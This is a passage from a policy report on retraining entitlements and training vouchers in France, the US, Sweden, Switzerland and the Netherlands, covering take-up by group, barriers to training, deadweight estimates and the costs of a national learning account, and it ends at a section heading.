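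| Bildungskonto (Upper Austria), 2016 | Least educated | Take-up of 0.7% | Overall take-up of 1.6% | 0.4 |
| Learning account (Scotland), 2011–18 | Self-employed | 4–5% | 11% | 0.4 |

Upper Austria's scheme originally admitted only workers with a mid-level education, such as an apprenticeship. It let in people with the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving exam, in 2004, and graduates on low incomes in 2010. Because of these restrictions, graduates are clearly under-represented, the reverse of the French pattern before 2018. Workers with a mid-level education used the scheme more than average until the region widened eligibility, and by 2016 their take-up had fallen slightly below average. The scheme never attracted many of the least educated, even though it paid them a higher share of the cost.

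Nearly half of the people who used training vouchers in Flanders before 2015 were highly educated. The government then limited the scheme to workers with low or medium education.

Canada's learn$ave pilot admitted only people on low incomes, but participants were better educated than the eligible population and more likely to have a job. About 55% of participants at the three trial sites were recent immigrants, who tended to be well educated. The OECD thinks many of them probably wanted recognition for qualifications from abroad. A means test may therefore mostly attract educated people with low incomes. Geneva's means-tested voucher was better at reaching people with little education. Over 25% of recipients had not completed compulsory schooling, partly because the canton has a large foreign population.

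In a 2007 survey, people with higher qualifications and people with very low or no qualifications were over-represented among users of Scotland's entitlement, while those in between were under-represented. The result is uncertain because many respondents skipped the question about qualifications. In 2012 Scotland withdrew eligibility from people with degrees.

In *Individual Learning Accounts*, a presentation he gave as the OECD's director for employment, Scarpetta (2020) concluded that targeting can help, but that the most disadvantaged remain under-represented even then. The evidence from Upper Austria and Canada fits this well. France's jobseekers and Geneva's voucher are partial exceptions, because in both cases the scheme reached people with little education roughly in proportion to their numbers or better. Jobseekers in France also had a public employment service that could tell them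 about the scheme.

A high ratio does not always mean that a group benefits. French temporary workers used the CPF at a rate of 1.9% in 2016, compared with 0.9% for all employees, so their ratio was about 2.1. But many of them took compulsory certificates, such as those for driving forklifts or working with electrical equipment, that their agencies had previously paid for, so some of the benefit probably went to the employer.

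The OECD had no detailed figures on the education or jobs of users in Singapore or Tuscany. In Singapore, basic computing courses, such as how to use a smartphone, made up four of the five most popular courses among people aged 60 and over, and two of the top five among those aged 40 to 59. The credit evidently reaches some people with few digital skills, but the rankings don't show how many, or whether they are still working. In Tuscany, people could get the card only with help from an adviser at the public employment service, which kept numbers low. About 3% of unemployed people a year took part in Arezzo and Pistoia, the two cities with data.

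### Who gets training under WIOA

The US system is the clearest counter-example to the Matthew effect. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million records of WIOA participants, most from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of participants received any training.

That figure understates how often people who apply for training get it, because most people in the records came for help looking for work, such as job matching or careers advice. Two streams, one for adults in general and one for displaced workers, pay for most adult training. About 500,000 people a year take part in them, and around 200,000 of those, or 40%, receive training vouchers. That is still few people compared with the 6.1 million highly exposed workers in the country who have little capacity to absorb a job loss.

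Trainees were much poorer than other participants. Among trainees, 62.5% had low incomes, compared with 20.2% of the others, and trainees had earned roughly half as much before joining. They were also younger, with a median age of 30 compared with 39, and slightly less educated. The rules explain much of this. The general adult stream, which gives priority to people who receive public assistance or have low incomes, funded just over half of the training, while the stream for displaced workers funded 23%.

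In 2016, people who had finished high school but gone no further were over-represented among holders of training accounts in both Michigan and Washington State, according to the OECD. People who had not finished high school were clearly under-represented in Michigan but over-represented in Washington's stream for adults in general. Local boards decide whom to train, so two states can apply the same federal law and serve different people.

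WIOA is also the only large scheme for which researchers have compared trainees' previous jobs with AI exposure scores. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. More trainees came from the most exposed fifth of occupations than from any other fifth. Trainees from more exposed occupations were more likely to be women, had more education and had earned slightly more than the others.

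Their comparison with national surveys is more useful for judging representation. Trainees had almost the same mix of exposed and unexposed occupations as unemployed people nationwide. If unemployed people are the eligible group, the representation ratio for exposed workers is therefore about 1, meaning that WIOA trains them roughly in proportion to their share of that group.

This result has limits. Only 22% of the training records include occupation codes, because local boards can choose whether to report them, though Hyman and colleagues found that people with missing codes were otherwise similar. Their main exposure score dates from 2017, before language models, so it partly measures exposure to older kinds of automation. They also kept only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before training and the three after, which excludes trainees who had no job beforehand or did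 not find work again.

The most common previous jobs among trainees were customer service representative (4.2%) and cashier (3.5%), according to Jacobs and Canedy. Only customer service is highly exposed to language models. A share of 4.2% would mean that about 8,000 customer service workers receive a voucher each year, out of well over two million in the occupation. Another 16.9% of trainees came from the administrative and support services industry. That industry includes temporary staffing, cleaning and security firms, so its share is a poor guide to how many trainees were office clerks.

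### How far the schemes reach each exposed group

Almost no scheme publishes take-up by AI exposure. France's figures sort workers into managers and a few other broad categories, which group programmers with hotel managers and payroll clerks with shop assistants. The account holds data on each user's work history, so the Caisse des Dépôts could probably produce a breakdown by occupation. The only direct evidence on exposure comes from Hyman and colleagues' work on WIOA. For other schemes, exposure has to be inferred from pay, education and age.

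Retraining entitlements reach exposed professionals in France but mostly miss them in the United States. French managers use their accounts about 1.6 times as often as the average worker, and many managers are in exposed occupations. The usual criticism that the scheme helps the well-off is therefore partly evidence that it reaches exposed people, though these professionals also have the most savings and the least need for public help. In the United States, a financial analyst who loses a job could qualify for the displaced worker stream, but that stream pays for less than a quarter of the training, and the typical trainee is a young person on a low income. England's loan is too new to have data on its users.

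Retraining entitlements partly reach clerical and customer service workers. In the United States, these workers' share of training places seems to match their share of unemployed people, but there are very few places and workers generally have to be out of work first. In France, whether the entitlement reaches them has not been measured. The fall in the number of workers using their accounts and the low share of older users are bad signs. Many clerical workers have a baccalauréat, so the figures on education do not settle the question. Those who become jobseekers are more likely to be reached, because French jobseekers use the account often, whatever their level of education. However, an entitlement that works mainly after a layoff loses much of its advantage over ordinary help for unemployed people.

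Retraining programmes mostly miss young people who cannot find entry-level work, or have no data on them. In France, people aged 16 to 25 rose from 9% of users in 2020 to about 15% in 2026, but driving licences explain some of the increase, and graduates still looking for a first job have little or no credit to use. WIOA trains many people in their twenties, about 30% of whom already have a job when they enter, but its records do not identify graduates looking for a first job in a field where AI has reduced hiring. Studies that link trainees to AI exposure scores rely on a previous occupation, which these young people do not have.

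## Why eligible workers do not train

Adults who want training but do not get it blame a lack of time far more often than the cost. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills covered people aged 25 to 65 in about 30 countries, and 24% of them had wanted to take a job-related course, or an additional one, in the previous year but could not. Of this group, 48% gave work or family commitments as the main reason, 14% had found no suitable course and 13% named the cost, according to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* The time and cost answers overlap, because a worker who could afford to cut their hours would have more time.

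The survey's question about obstacles went only to people who wanted to train. About half of all adults neither took a course nor wanted one. An obstacle was reported by 30% of graduates, 20% of adults who had finished upper secondary school and 15% of those who had not. Adults without upper secondary education are only a third as likely as graduates to train, so their figure is low mostly because fewer of them try. Removing practical obstacles would probably help graduates first.

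### Price

The best evidence on how price affects training comes from France's co-payment, which began on 2 May 2024 at a flat 100 euros. Before then, workers with enough credit paid nothing. Jobseekers still pay nothing, so they can serve as a comparison group.

In the following year, 15.8% fewer people used their accounts than in the year before, according to budget directorate figures that Capus reports. Use by employees fell by 26%, while use by jobseekers rose by 7%. If employees' use would otherwise have grown as jobseekers' did, the 100-euro charge reduced it by about 31% (0.74 / 1.07 = 0.69). That would be a very large response, since the charge was about 6% of the average price of a course.

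The share of users with a baccalauréat or less fell from 62% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, and the share of non-managers fell from 83% to 79%. Among users in work, the share without a baccalauréat had already fallen substantially in 2024, but it held steady among jobseekers, who are exempt from the charge. This is the pattern to expect if a small charge puts off low-paid workers more than managers.

Capus nevertheless writes that the causal link is not firmly established, and he asks for a proper evaluation once more time has passed. Other changes in the same months make the effect of the charge hard to isolate:

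- In January 2024 the government let people use their accounts for motorcycle licences, and about 133,000 did so that year. From 18 May it refused to pay for a car or motorcycle licence for anyone who already had one of either kind. Buyers took out 95% of the year's motorcycle courses in the first half of the year, so the "before" period includes a short-lived boom.
- Workers rushed to buy courses before the charge began. Leaving out motorcycle licences, applications in April 2024 were 50% higher than a year earlier, France compétences reports. People not registered as jobseekers made 47% of their applications for the year between January and April, compared with 38% for jobseekers. The rush therefore inflated the baseline more for the group that had to pay.
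- The share of users with little schooling had already begun to fall between 2022 and 2023, before the charge existed.
- In February 2025 the government stopped paying for most courses on starting a business, which the self-employed in particular had used.

Comparing 2023 with 2025 avoids both the rush and the motorcycle boom. France compétences counted 1.34 million applications in 2023, after cancellations. The Caisse des Dépôts gives the same figure for 2025, but its count appears to include applications later cancelled. If people cancelled as often as in 2024, the comparable figure for 2025 is about 1.25 million. Jobseekers' share of applications rose from about 30% in 2021–23 to between 41% and 43% in 2025. On these rough numbers, workers used their accounts between a fifth and a quarter less in 2025 than in 2023. The rush therefore does not explain the whole fall. The new limits on driving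 licences and business courses explain some of it, and the charge probably deterred workers too, though nobody has yet measured that effect well.

The ceilings that France introduced in 2026 raise the price much more for some courses. A data analyst course lasts 126 hours and costs 8,100 euros on average, so under the 1,500-euro limit for short certificates, a worker without other funding would have to pay 6,600 euros. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale cited a 70-hour building renovation course that costs 3,750 euros and now leaves trainees with 2,250 euros to pay. Jobseekers are exempt from the ceilings, as are workers whose employer or another funder contributes. The Caisse des Dépôts expects the ceilings to make 10% to 15% of people give up on training. Accepted applications fell from 78,128 in February 2026 to 16,769 in March, but many people had bought courses in January to avoid the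 new rules, so the size of that drop is weak evidence of the long-run effect.

Extra money does not always lead to extra training. French employers who fail to hold legally required career interviews must pay a penalty into the worker's training account. Between 2020 and 2024 they paid in 182.1 million euros, and workers spent 8.4 million of it, or about 5%. Workers dismissed after a collective agreement changed their conditions received 15.1 million euros and spent about 13%. Workers spent 71% of employers' voluntary contributions, which employers usually made after a worker asked for help with a particular course. The account uses up a worker's ordinary credit first, which lowers all of these percentages. Even so, the gap suggests that a larger balance does little to increase training among people who have no course in mind.

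### Time and lost earnings

Retraining for a new occupation takes a lot of time. In 2024, CPF courses for qualifications on the main French register lasted 256 hours on average. An office clerk who studied for three hours a week would need about 85 weeks to finish a course of that length. Of the employees who completed a CPF course in November 2021, 26% said they had trained during working hours, when the employer has to keep paying them. Most of the others presumably studied in their own time.

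Making courses cheap does not give workers time to take them. In Singapore, which offers a generous training credit, at least 60% of adults who could not take a course they wanted blamed a lack of time. In France, lack of time became a more common reason over the past decade, while the country made training free for many workers. Part of that rise may be because people choose a single reason and fewer of them would have named cost. Women, who make up most clerical workers, are also more likely than men to report an obstacle to training (27% against 20%), and the gap is still about five points after adjusting for education and occupation.

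Jobseekers have more time than people in work and take longer courses, averaging 92 hours in 2024 compared with 53. Of the roughly 470,000 CPF courses that jobseekers bought that year, 71% came with some payment during training, usually ordinary unemployment benefit. This income may be one reason why jobseekers use the account so much.

Governments can pay for time off to train, which gives workers similar support before they lose their jobs. France's projet de transition professionnelle gives paid leave to employees who want to retrain for another occupation. Those who earn up to twice the minimum wage keep their full pay. The money is limited, and regional bodies run by employers and unions decide which applications to fund.

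Sweden has gone further with its transition study support (omställningsstudiestöd), introduced in autumn 2022. It replaces 80% of previous earnings, up to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study, and recipients can also borrow. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, and the course must strengthen their position in the labour market. Most public education in Sweden is free, so the scheme mainly has to cover lost earnings.

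Demand was high, with 68,900 applicants by the end of 2024, but only 23% of the 61,700 decisions made by then were positive, according to Sweden's student finance agency, CSN. About 14,000 people were therefore approved, in a workforce of more than five million. In 2023 the agency paid 577 million kronor to some 5,200 people, or around 110,000 kronor (9,500 euros) each. The average French CPF course costs 1,647 euros, so a government that paid for time as well as tuition could help far fewer people with the same budget.

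The support has mostly gone to people who were already well placed. In the first two application rounds, most applicants were highly educated and worked in occupations with a low risk of replacement by AI, according to *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?* (2024), an analysis from the Swedish policy institute SNS. People at greater risk of unemployment were only slightly more likely to apply, and recipients had more education and a lower risk of unemployment than applicants the agency rejected. Fredriksson and Seim (2024), who presented the analysis, noted that structural change tends to hit hardest those who are older, have less education, live in rural areas or work in jobs with a high risk of automation. The scheme therefore reached the most vulnerable workers least. However, replacement risk is narrower than AI exposure, so some of these applicants may still have worked in exposed occupations.

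Women received between 63% and 67% of the grants in each of the first three rounds (CSN, 2024). Of the 7,048 people with a grant by mid-2024, 923 (13%) were 55 or older, and 19 were under 30. The work requirement rules out nearly everyone at the start of a career, including young people who cannot find entry-level jobs.

Long waits probably made the skew worse. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, blames them on a short preparation period, missing computer systems, complicated rules and many ineligible applicants. Many people had to begin studying before they knew whether they would be paid, a risk that is easier to take with savings or a secure job. Hjortsberg expected that from 2025 applicants would get decisions before their studies began. But in 2026 the agencies involved told the government that they could find no further cost-effective way to shorten the wait, according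 to *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd*, a report by Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency.

CSN also disagreed with the unions and employers who negotiated the scheme about what it means to "strengthen" a worker's position. CSN required an improvement on the applicant's current position, while the negotiators wanted to leave the choice to the individual. Under CSN's stricter reading, a secretary with a steady job might struggle to get support for a move to equally paid work in a safer field, although a retraining entitlement ought to make such early moves possible.

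Sweden's experience shows that many workers want paid time to study, but not how many would have studied without it. It also gives no reason to think that paid time alone will bring in the workers who train least.

### Information and guidance

Some workers and employers don't know what help is available. French workers are exempt from the co-payment if their employer contributes, yet in 2024, 71% of firms with fewer than ten employees had never heard of this option. Only about 2% of larger firms had used it in the previous three years. Employers contributed to 45,759 of the 1.39 million applications that have been exempt from the co-payment since 2024.

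Governments usually advertise their schemes to everyone. The OECD reports that 51% of users of the Dutch STAP subsidy had heard of it on the internet or social media, 25% through traditional media such as television and newspapers, and 20% from posters at employment offices. Training providers did much of the advertising, since each new applicant was a potential customer. These channels suit people who are already looking for a course. Singapore and Lithuania run telephone helplines for people who struggle with the websites, and Czech employment offices help in person. None of this shows whether advertising or advice leads people to train who otherwise would not.

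Studies that can test whether informing eligible workers leads more of them to train have mixed results. In 2009, US states began writing to people on unemployment benefit to say that they might qualify for a Pell Grant and encourage them to study. *A Letter and Encouragement* (Barr and Turner, 2018) uses differences in when states sent the letters and finds that they raised enrolment by about 4 percentage points, or 40%. That is a large effect for an inexpensive letter, though it came during a deep recession, when there were few jobs to take instead.

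In two randomised trials in Germany, telling people in work about a training subsidy did not make them more likely to use it. Görlitz and Tamm (2017), in *Information, financial aid and training participation*, studied a voucher that halved course fees. Only a quarter of eligible employees knew about it. Telephoning a random group to explain the voucher made many more of them aware of it, but did not increase their use of it or their participation in training. Van den Berg, Dauth and colleagues (2023), in *Informing employees in small and medium-sized firms about training*, sent brochures about a different subsidy to 10,000 randomly chosen workers. Awareness more than doubled, but use of the subsidy did not change. Workers under 45 did take more unsubsidised training.

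The most likely explanation for the difference is that unemployed people had time to study, and a letter told them how to pay for it. The German employees also lacked information, but they faced other obstacles that remained after they were informed. Trials of counselling for people who already have a voucher mostly concern which course they choose, so they provide little evidence on how to reach people who never apply.

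### Doubts about the payoff and earlier schooling

Half of adults do not want to train, which is harder to explain. The OECD suggests that many have had few relevant courses within reach, gained little from past education or see little connection between training and the jobs available. Among people who do train, 46% found their job-related course very useful, 31% moderately useful and fewer than 10% not useful at all. But they chose to enrol, so their answers are weak evidence of what a reluctant worker would gain. People who had trained earned 17% more than others, and 7% more after adjusting for differences in education, occupation and other traits. The OECD warns that better-paid and more motivated people may be more likely to train in the first place.

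Doubts about the payoff can be reasonable, especially late in a career. Suppose a worker gives up a fifth of a year's pay to study under the Swedish scheme and then earns 5% more. Recovering the loss takes four years, before tax, and a 62-year-old may retire first. Adults aged 55 to 65 are 8 to 9 percentage points less likely than the youngest adults to report an obstacle to training. Since they also train less, a lack of interest probably matters more for them than a lack of time. The survey cannot distinguish workers who have sensibly decided that a course is not worth it from those who underestimate what they could learn.

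Limited earlier schooling also holds people back. According to the OECD, among adults who read most often in daily life, 68% of graduates take part in training, compared with 42% of those without upper secondary education. These frequent readers are presumably comfortable with written material, so weak reading skills cannot account for all of the gap. Less-educated workers may also hold jobs where employers offer little training, which would produce the same pattern. The OECD finds that gaps in participation have narrowed somewhat since its previous survey a decade ago.

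The application process can add to the disadvantage. Baiocco (2020), in *The state of play of evidence*, a review for the European Commission, concluded that paperwork and the need for initiative skew individual subsidies towards the highly educated unless governments target the subsidies and remove other obstacles. Sweden's scheme closely fits that description.

### How the barriers rank for clerical and older displaced workers

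For clerical workers who still have a job, the evidence is strongest for price as an obstacle, because the French charge allows a comparison over time and with an exempt group. Time is probably the larger obstacle, but the evidence for it comes from surveys and the popularity of paid leave. Lack of information ranks lower, since two German trials provided information and take-up did not change. Poor schooling matters less for this group than for others, because most clerical workers have finished secondary school. Doubts about the payoff rank last only because evidence on them is lacking, and a secretary may have good reason to wonder whether a short office software course would protect her from AI.

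The explanations rank differently for displaced workers in their late fifties. Lack of information and encouragement has the best evidence, from the American letters, although that estimate covers unemployed people of all ages. Doubts about whether training will help come second, because older adults train less but report fewer obstacles. Poor schooling is third, and it affects older people more, because they left school when fewer pupils stayed on. Time matters less after a layoff, as long as unemployment benefit continues during the course. Price is the weakest explanation in France, where jobseekers pay neither the charge nor the amount above the ceilings, but it would matter for a worker whose balance is too small for a long course.

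## How much subsidised training would have happened anyway

Some of the training that an entitlement pays for would have happened without it. Researchers and auditors who have measured this share, known as deadweight, often put it at about 60%, but estimates range from 30% to 90%.

### The cost of one additional trainee

If a subsidy costs S per user and a share d of users would have trained anyway, the government pays for everyone but gains only the remaining users:

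cost per additional trainee = S / (1 − d)

Suppose 100 workers each use a voucher worth 1,000 euros, and 60 of them would have taken the course anyway (a deadweight of 60%). The government spends 100,000 euros and gets 40 additional trainees, at 2,500 euros each. The cost per additional trainee would be about 1,430 euros at 30% deadweight and 10,000 euros at 90%. The average course in France's training account costs 1,647 euros, so if deadweight there were 60%, each additional trainee would cost about 4,100 euros.

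Providers can further increase the cost per additional trainee by raising their prices. If they charge 1,200 euros for the same course and the voucher covers the whole price, each additional trainee costs the government 1,200 / 0.4 = 3,000 euros. If the voucher stays at 1,000 euros, workers have to pay the other 200 euros themselves, and fewer of those who needed the subsidy will enrol. If the number of additional trainees falls from 40 to 32 while the other 60 still use their vouchers, the government spends 92,000 euros, or 2,875 per additional trainee. Workers without a voucher also pay the higher price.

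A co-payment can have a similar effect. Someone who would have paid 1,000 euros for a course will also pay 100, so a charge mainly deters people who would not have trained without the subsidy. If a 100-euro charge puts off 10 of the 40 additional trainees and none of the other 60, total spending falls to 81,000 euros, but the cost per additional trainee rises to 2,700 euros.

### Vouchers given out at random

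Randomised trials can measure deadweight directly. If 20% of people offered a subsidy use it, but participation is only 8 percentage points higher than in the control group, then 12 of every 20 users would have trained anyway, a deadweight of 60%.

In January 2006 the Swiss Federal Statistical Office sent training vouchers to 2,437 people aged 20 to 60, picked at random from its labour force survey. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 francs and could be spent on any course that started by July, including one already under way. Neither the recipients nor the 14,000 people in the comparison group knew about the experiment. *Money Matters* (Messer and Wolter, 2009) reports that 18.4% of recipients redeemed their voucher. About 40% of recipients took a fee-paying course, compared with 34% of the comparison group. The paper estimates the deadweight, the share of subsidised training that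 would have happened anyway, at about 60%.

The same trial also gave a much lower estimate of deadweight. Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, followed participants for another year, which left 1,422 recipients and 9,099 others. In this smaller sample, recipients were 12 percentage points more likely to have taken a course in 2006. Van der Steeg and van Elk (2015), in *The effect of schooling vouchers on higher education enrollment and completion*, used the journal version of that study to put deadweight at 30%.

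Both estimates may be biased. People who train seem more likely to keep answering the survey, so a sample that had lost 41% of its voucher recipients may have kept too many voucher users and understated deadweight. Messer and Wolter's estimate probably overstates it, because it records only whether a person took any course. Someone who used the voucher to add a second course therefore counts as deadweight, and 35% of voucher users took two or more courses, compared with 26% of trainees in the comparison group. The true figure for the trial probably lies between the two. Messer and Wolter expect a permanent scheme to have more deadweight, partly because employers might cut their own spending on training. They also point out that providers are unlikely to react to a six-month trial, so it cannot show what happens to prices.

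Researchers disagree about whether the vouchers displaced training that employers paid for. The share of people who took only employer-paid courses was 2.8 percentage points lower among voucher recipients. Van der Steeg and van Elk consider this crowding out, and the British research centre What Works Growth warns policymakers about that risk in *How to evaluate employment training*. But Schwerdt and colleagues found no change in the share of people who took at least one employer-paid course, which suggests that recipients added a course of their own to those their employers paid for.

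Messer and Wolter concluded that the 200-franc vouchers paid only for training that would have happened anyway, since 12.6% of recipients used them but participation did not rise by a statistically significant amount. That conclusion is shaky, because in the later sample these vouchers raised participation in courses that people paid for themselves by 10 percentage points. Doubling the value from 750 to 1,500 francs made little difference overall, though among people in work the larger voucher had about twice the effect. Half of the recipients also had access to a free advice line, but they were no more likely than the others to redeem their vouchers.

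One year after the vouchers were issued, Schwerdt and colleagues found no effect on pay or employment. They could rule out an average pay gain of more than about 1% across all recipients. But the voucher led only about 11 in every 100 recipients to train, so a 1% average gain could mean a 9% gain for each of those 11. Courses averaging 42 hours were unlikely to raise pay that much.

The Dutch trial, which had 1,266 participants, offered 1,000-euro training vouchers to mostly low-skilled workers in four sectors. Those offered a voucher had two years to use it, and 41% did. Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink (2014), in *The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers*, report that participation in training rose by almost 20 percentage points from a base of 45%, and that almost 60% of the training funded by vouchers would have happened anyway. Calculating that share from the rounded rates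 gives 51%, so a fair estimate is between a half and three fifths. The vouchers shifted people towards more general training, which is useful with more than one employer, but did not affect monthly wages or moves between jobs.

Canada's learn$ave project tested a savings account instead of a voucher. The government matched what people on low incomes saved for education or for starting a small business. Three trial sites randomly assigned volunteers to matched savings, matched savings plus money management training and closer support, or neither, with about 1,195 people in each group. Leckie, Hui and colleagues reported the results in *Learning to Save, Saving to Learn*. Between 64% and 69% of the people offered matched savings used the matched money, according to Financial Capability Strategy's summary, *Learn$ave individual development accounts project*. But enrolment in education rose by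 only 6.6 percentage points with savings alone and 8.2 with the extra support, according to Broecke.

By the same arithmetic, nearly nine in ten users would have enrolled anyway. That figure overstates the deadweight, because some participants spent the money on a business and others may have taken longer courses than they could otherwise afford. The additional enrolment was in higher education, not short courses, and higher education completion rose by 5 to 6 points. Broecke considers higher education the kind of training most likely to raise earnings, but higher enrolment is not evidence that earnings rose.

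### Deadweight is highest among people who already train

The clearest case is a Dutch programme for teachers. In 2008 the government began offering vouchers that paid for teachers to take a bachelor's or master's degree and for schools to hire a substitute while they studied. About 7,500 teachers applied within seven weeks, and the money ran out, so those who applied after a certain day got nothing that year. Van der Steeg and van Elk compared degree applicants from before and after that day. Of the applicants who never received a voucher, 77% enrolled anyway. The voucher raised enrolment by 9 to 22 points, which implies that between 78% and 91% of the subsidised enrolments would have happened without it. At the average first-year grant of 6,324 euros, each additional enrolment cost between about 29,000 and 70,000 euros.

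These people had already decided to apply, so a high figure is unsurprising. However, the voucher raised enrolment by 20 to 24 points in programmes of one to two years, compared with only 6 to 12 points in programmes of a year or less, which the schools often funded. The trials of short courses may therefore overstate the deadweight of serious retraining for workers who need to change occupation.

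Van der Steeg and van Elk cite a study by Leuven and Oosterbeek of a Dutch tax deduction for employers' training costs that depended on the worker's age. Employers mostly postponed training until they could claim the deduction. A simple comparison of workers on either side of the age limit would therefore have made the policy look effective, even though it created little new training.

The evidence on Germany's Bildungsprämie, the half-price voucher from the telephone trial described earlier, is less direct. The scheme closed at the end of 2021. In 2010 and 2011 it paid up to 500 euros towards work-related courses for employees on low and middle incomes, but only if their employer contributed nothing. In their 2016 working paper, Görlitz and Tamm report that the government issued about 95,000 vouchers in 2011, enough for 0.4% of the 25 million eligible employees. Physical therapists made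 up about 17% of users but less than 1% of those eligible. Women in health jobs more often pay for their own training, so many of these users would presumably have trained without the voucher. The subsidy was also small in practice, since German trainees who paid anything towards their courses paid a median of 230 euros, and the voucher would have saved them 115.

In Upper Austria, auditors concluded that 63% of people who used the region's learning account would have trained anyway, according to Broecke. Users could claim only after finishing the course, so they had to pay for it first. In Geneva, 86% of users surveyed said they already intended to train when they heard about the voucher, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

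| Scheme | Who received the offer | Share who used it | Rise in participation | Deadweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss voucher, Messer and Wolter | Random sample of adults | 18% | 6 points, from 34% | 60% |
| Swiss voucher, Schwerdt and colleagues | The same, if still in the survey in 2007 | 18% (all recipients) | 12 points, from 33% | About 30% |
| Dutch voucher | Mostly low-skilled workers | 41% | Almost 20 points, from 45% | Almost 60% |
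| learn$ave (Canada) | Volunteers on low incomes | 64–69% | 7–8 points | Up to about 90% |
| Dutch teacher voucher | Teachers who had applied | 95% | 9–22 points, from 77% | 78–91% |
| Bildungskonto (Upper Austria) | Users of the account | n/a | n/a | 63% |

### The people who may gain most use vouchers least

In Switzerland, 9.5% of recipients with only compulsory schooling redeemed their voucher, compared with 26.3% of those with a tertiary qualification. Messer and Wolter estimated that 38% of voucher users with only compulsory schooling would have trained anyway, compared with 91% of university graduates. If people with little education also gain more from a course, most of the money spent on a voucher open to everyone goes to those who benefit least. Schwerdt and colleagues reached that conclusion and doubted that untargeted vouchers improve pay or job prospects.

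Lower use among the least educated is well established, but larger gains are not. People with compulsory schooling who paid for a course earned 6.9% more the next year than similar people who did not, while there was no such difference among graduates. These comparisons can exaggerate the effect of training. For the whole sample, the estimated gain fell from 6.8% to 1.5% as Schwerdt and colleagues adjusted for more differences between trainees and others, and to about zero when they used the voucher lottery. Among people with compulsory schooling, those who won a voucher earned slightly less than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance.

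The lottery result is more hopeful for people with vocational training, which many clerical workers have. Their pay rose by 1.5% on average, just short of statistical significance. But that would mean a gain of about 13% for each additional trainee, which is hard to believe for a 42-hour course. In a study without a lottery, Fitzenberger and co-authors found no average gain in earnings from German vouchers for unemployed people after four years, but they did find benefits for low-skilled people and from degree courses.

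The gap in deadweight between education groups is also uncertain, because Messer and Wolter's figures imply only about 33 redeemed vouchers among people with compulsory schooling and about 50 among university graduates. Deadweight also did not rise steadily with education, since it was lowest (29%) among people whose highest qualification was the university entrance diploma. In the later sample, the vouchers raised participation in self-paid courses by 14.5 percentage points among graduates, compared with 6.9 points among people with compulsory schooling. One reason for the different result may be that many graduates already had a course from their employer, so Messer and Wolter would not have counted an additional course of their own.

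The Dutch trial shows that even a voucher restricted to low-skilled workers pays for some training that would have happened anyway. But it also drew some of the right people into training. They were less likely to have trained before than those who would have trained anyway, and they had slightly less education than those who did not train even with a voucher.

### What a national learning account could cost

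In *Costs and Benefits of an Individual Learning Account (ILA)*, Bussink and ter Weel (2022) simulated an account for all Dutch workers and jobseekers. Over a working life, it would give 37,500 euros of public money to each person with little education, 25,000 to those with a mid-level education and 7,500 to the highly educated. A levy of 0.5% of earnings would add to each account. In the model, extra training raises pay and employment, which increases tax revenue and reduces spending on unemployment benefits.

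The results depend on who uses the accounts. In one scenario, everyone doubles their current training, so the highly educated, who already train most, add the most hours. In the other, everyone spends half the money in their account, and people with little education add the most hours.

| Millions of euros a year, unless stated | Everyone doubles their training | Everyone spends half the account |
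|---|---|---|
| Extra training per year, little education | 12 hours | 33 hours |
| Extra training per year, highly educated | 22 hours | 15 hours |
| Cost of the subsidies | 783 | 1,267 |
| Extra tax and saved benefits | 916 | 982 |
| Balance for the government | +133 | −285 |
| Balance if returns to training are 50% higher | +824 | +100 |
| Balance if deadweight is 50% higher | +59 | −369 |
| Change in the gap in pay growth between the highly educated and people with little education | +0.5 points | −1.1 points |

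(The paper prints −269 for the higher deadweight in the second scenario, but its own tax and cost figures give −369.)

Changing the returns to training moves the balance much more than changing the deadweight, partly because Bussink and ter Weel assume little deadweight to begin with. They set it at 20% for people with little education, 33% for the middle group and 50% for the highly educated, then halve those rates because workers help to pay through the levy. The trials mostly found more deadweight. By linear extrapolation from the paper's own test, a deadweight of 60% would turn the surplus in the first scenario into a deficit. Halving the rates is also doubtful, since people who would have trained anyway are the least likely to be put off by having to contribute.

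The deficit in the second scenario also depends on the assumption that a year of training raises pay by 3% for people with little education and by 5% for the highly educated. If people with less education gained more, as Schwerdt and colleagues suspect, the scenario that favours them would look better. The balance counts only public money, and workers' average earnings rise by 0.5% to 0.6% in both scenarios, so the country may not lose even if the government does. The model also leaves out fraud and any rise in course prices, which would worsen the balance.

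### The case for accepting some deadweight

Supporters of universal schemes argue that rules meant to exclude people who would train anyway also put off the people the scheme is for. There is some evidence for this. When Scotland's learning account required a paper form, half of the packs the agency sent out led to an application and a fifth led to an open account. Broecke blames complexity for the slow start of France's account, when employees had to know their employer's industry code to find out which courses they could take. Germany's Bildungsprämie required a visit to an advice office to check eligibility, and hardly anyone used it in 2011. There is less support for the argument that stigma puts people off, since adults who miss out on training mostly cite lack of time, lack of suitable courses or cost.

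Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 office clerks are at risk. A simple universal scheme enrols 10% of them, of whom 60% would have trained anyway, which leaves 40 additional trainees. A restricted scheme with more paperwork enrols 2%, of whom 30% would have trained anyway, which leaves 14. The universal scheme trains almost three times as many additional clerks, but it also pays for everyone else who uses it. If each course costs 1,000 euros and clerks are one in ten of its users, the government spends 25,000 euros for each additional clerk. If clerks are half of its users, it spends 5,000 euros. Training additional people in other occupations has some value too, but they are not the workers a scheme for AI displacement most needs to reach.

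Deadweight is also a transfer, because the person who would have paid for the course keeps the money. That may be a reasonable use of public funds when the user is a jobseeker with few savings, but it is harder to justify for managers, who make up about a third of the people in work who use France's account.

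## Course choice, provider quality and fraud

Subsidised training does little for a worker if the course is poor or never takes place. In France, only 57% of people who enrol through the CPF pass their course, and driving lessons are the most popular purchase. Fraud has also cost several schemes large sums, and in the United Kingdom it ended a national programme within 15 months. Governments have since tightened their controls, but some of the new rules also make good courses harder to buy.

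### Why subsidised training markets go wrong

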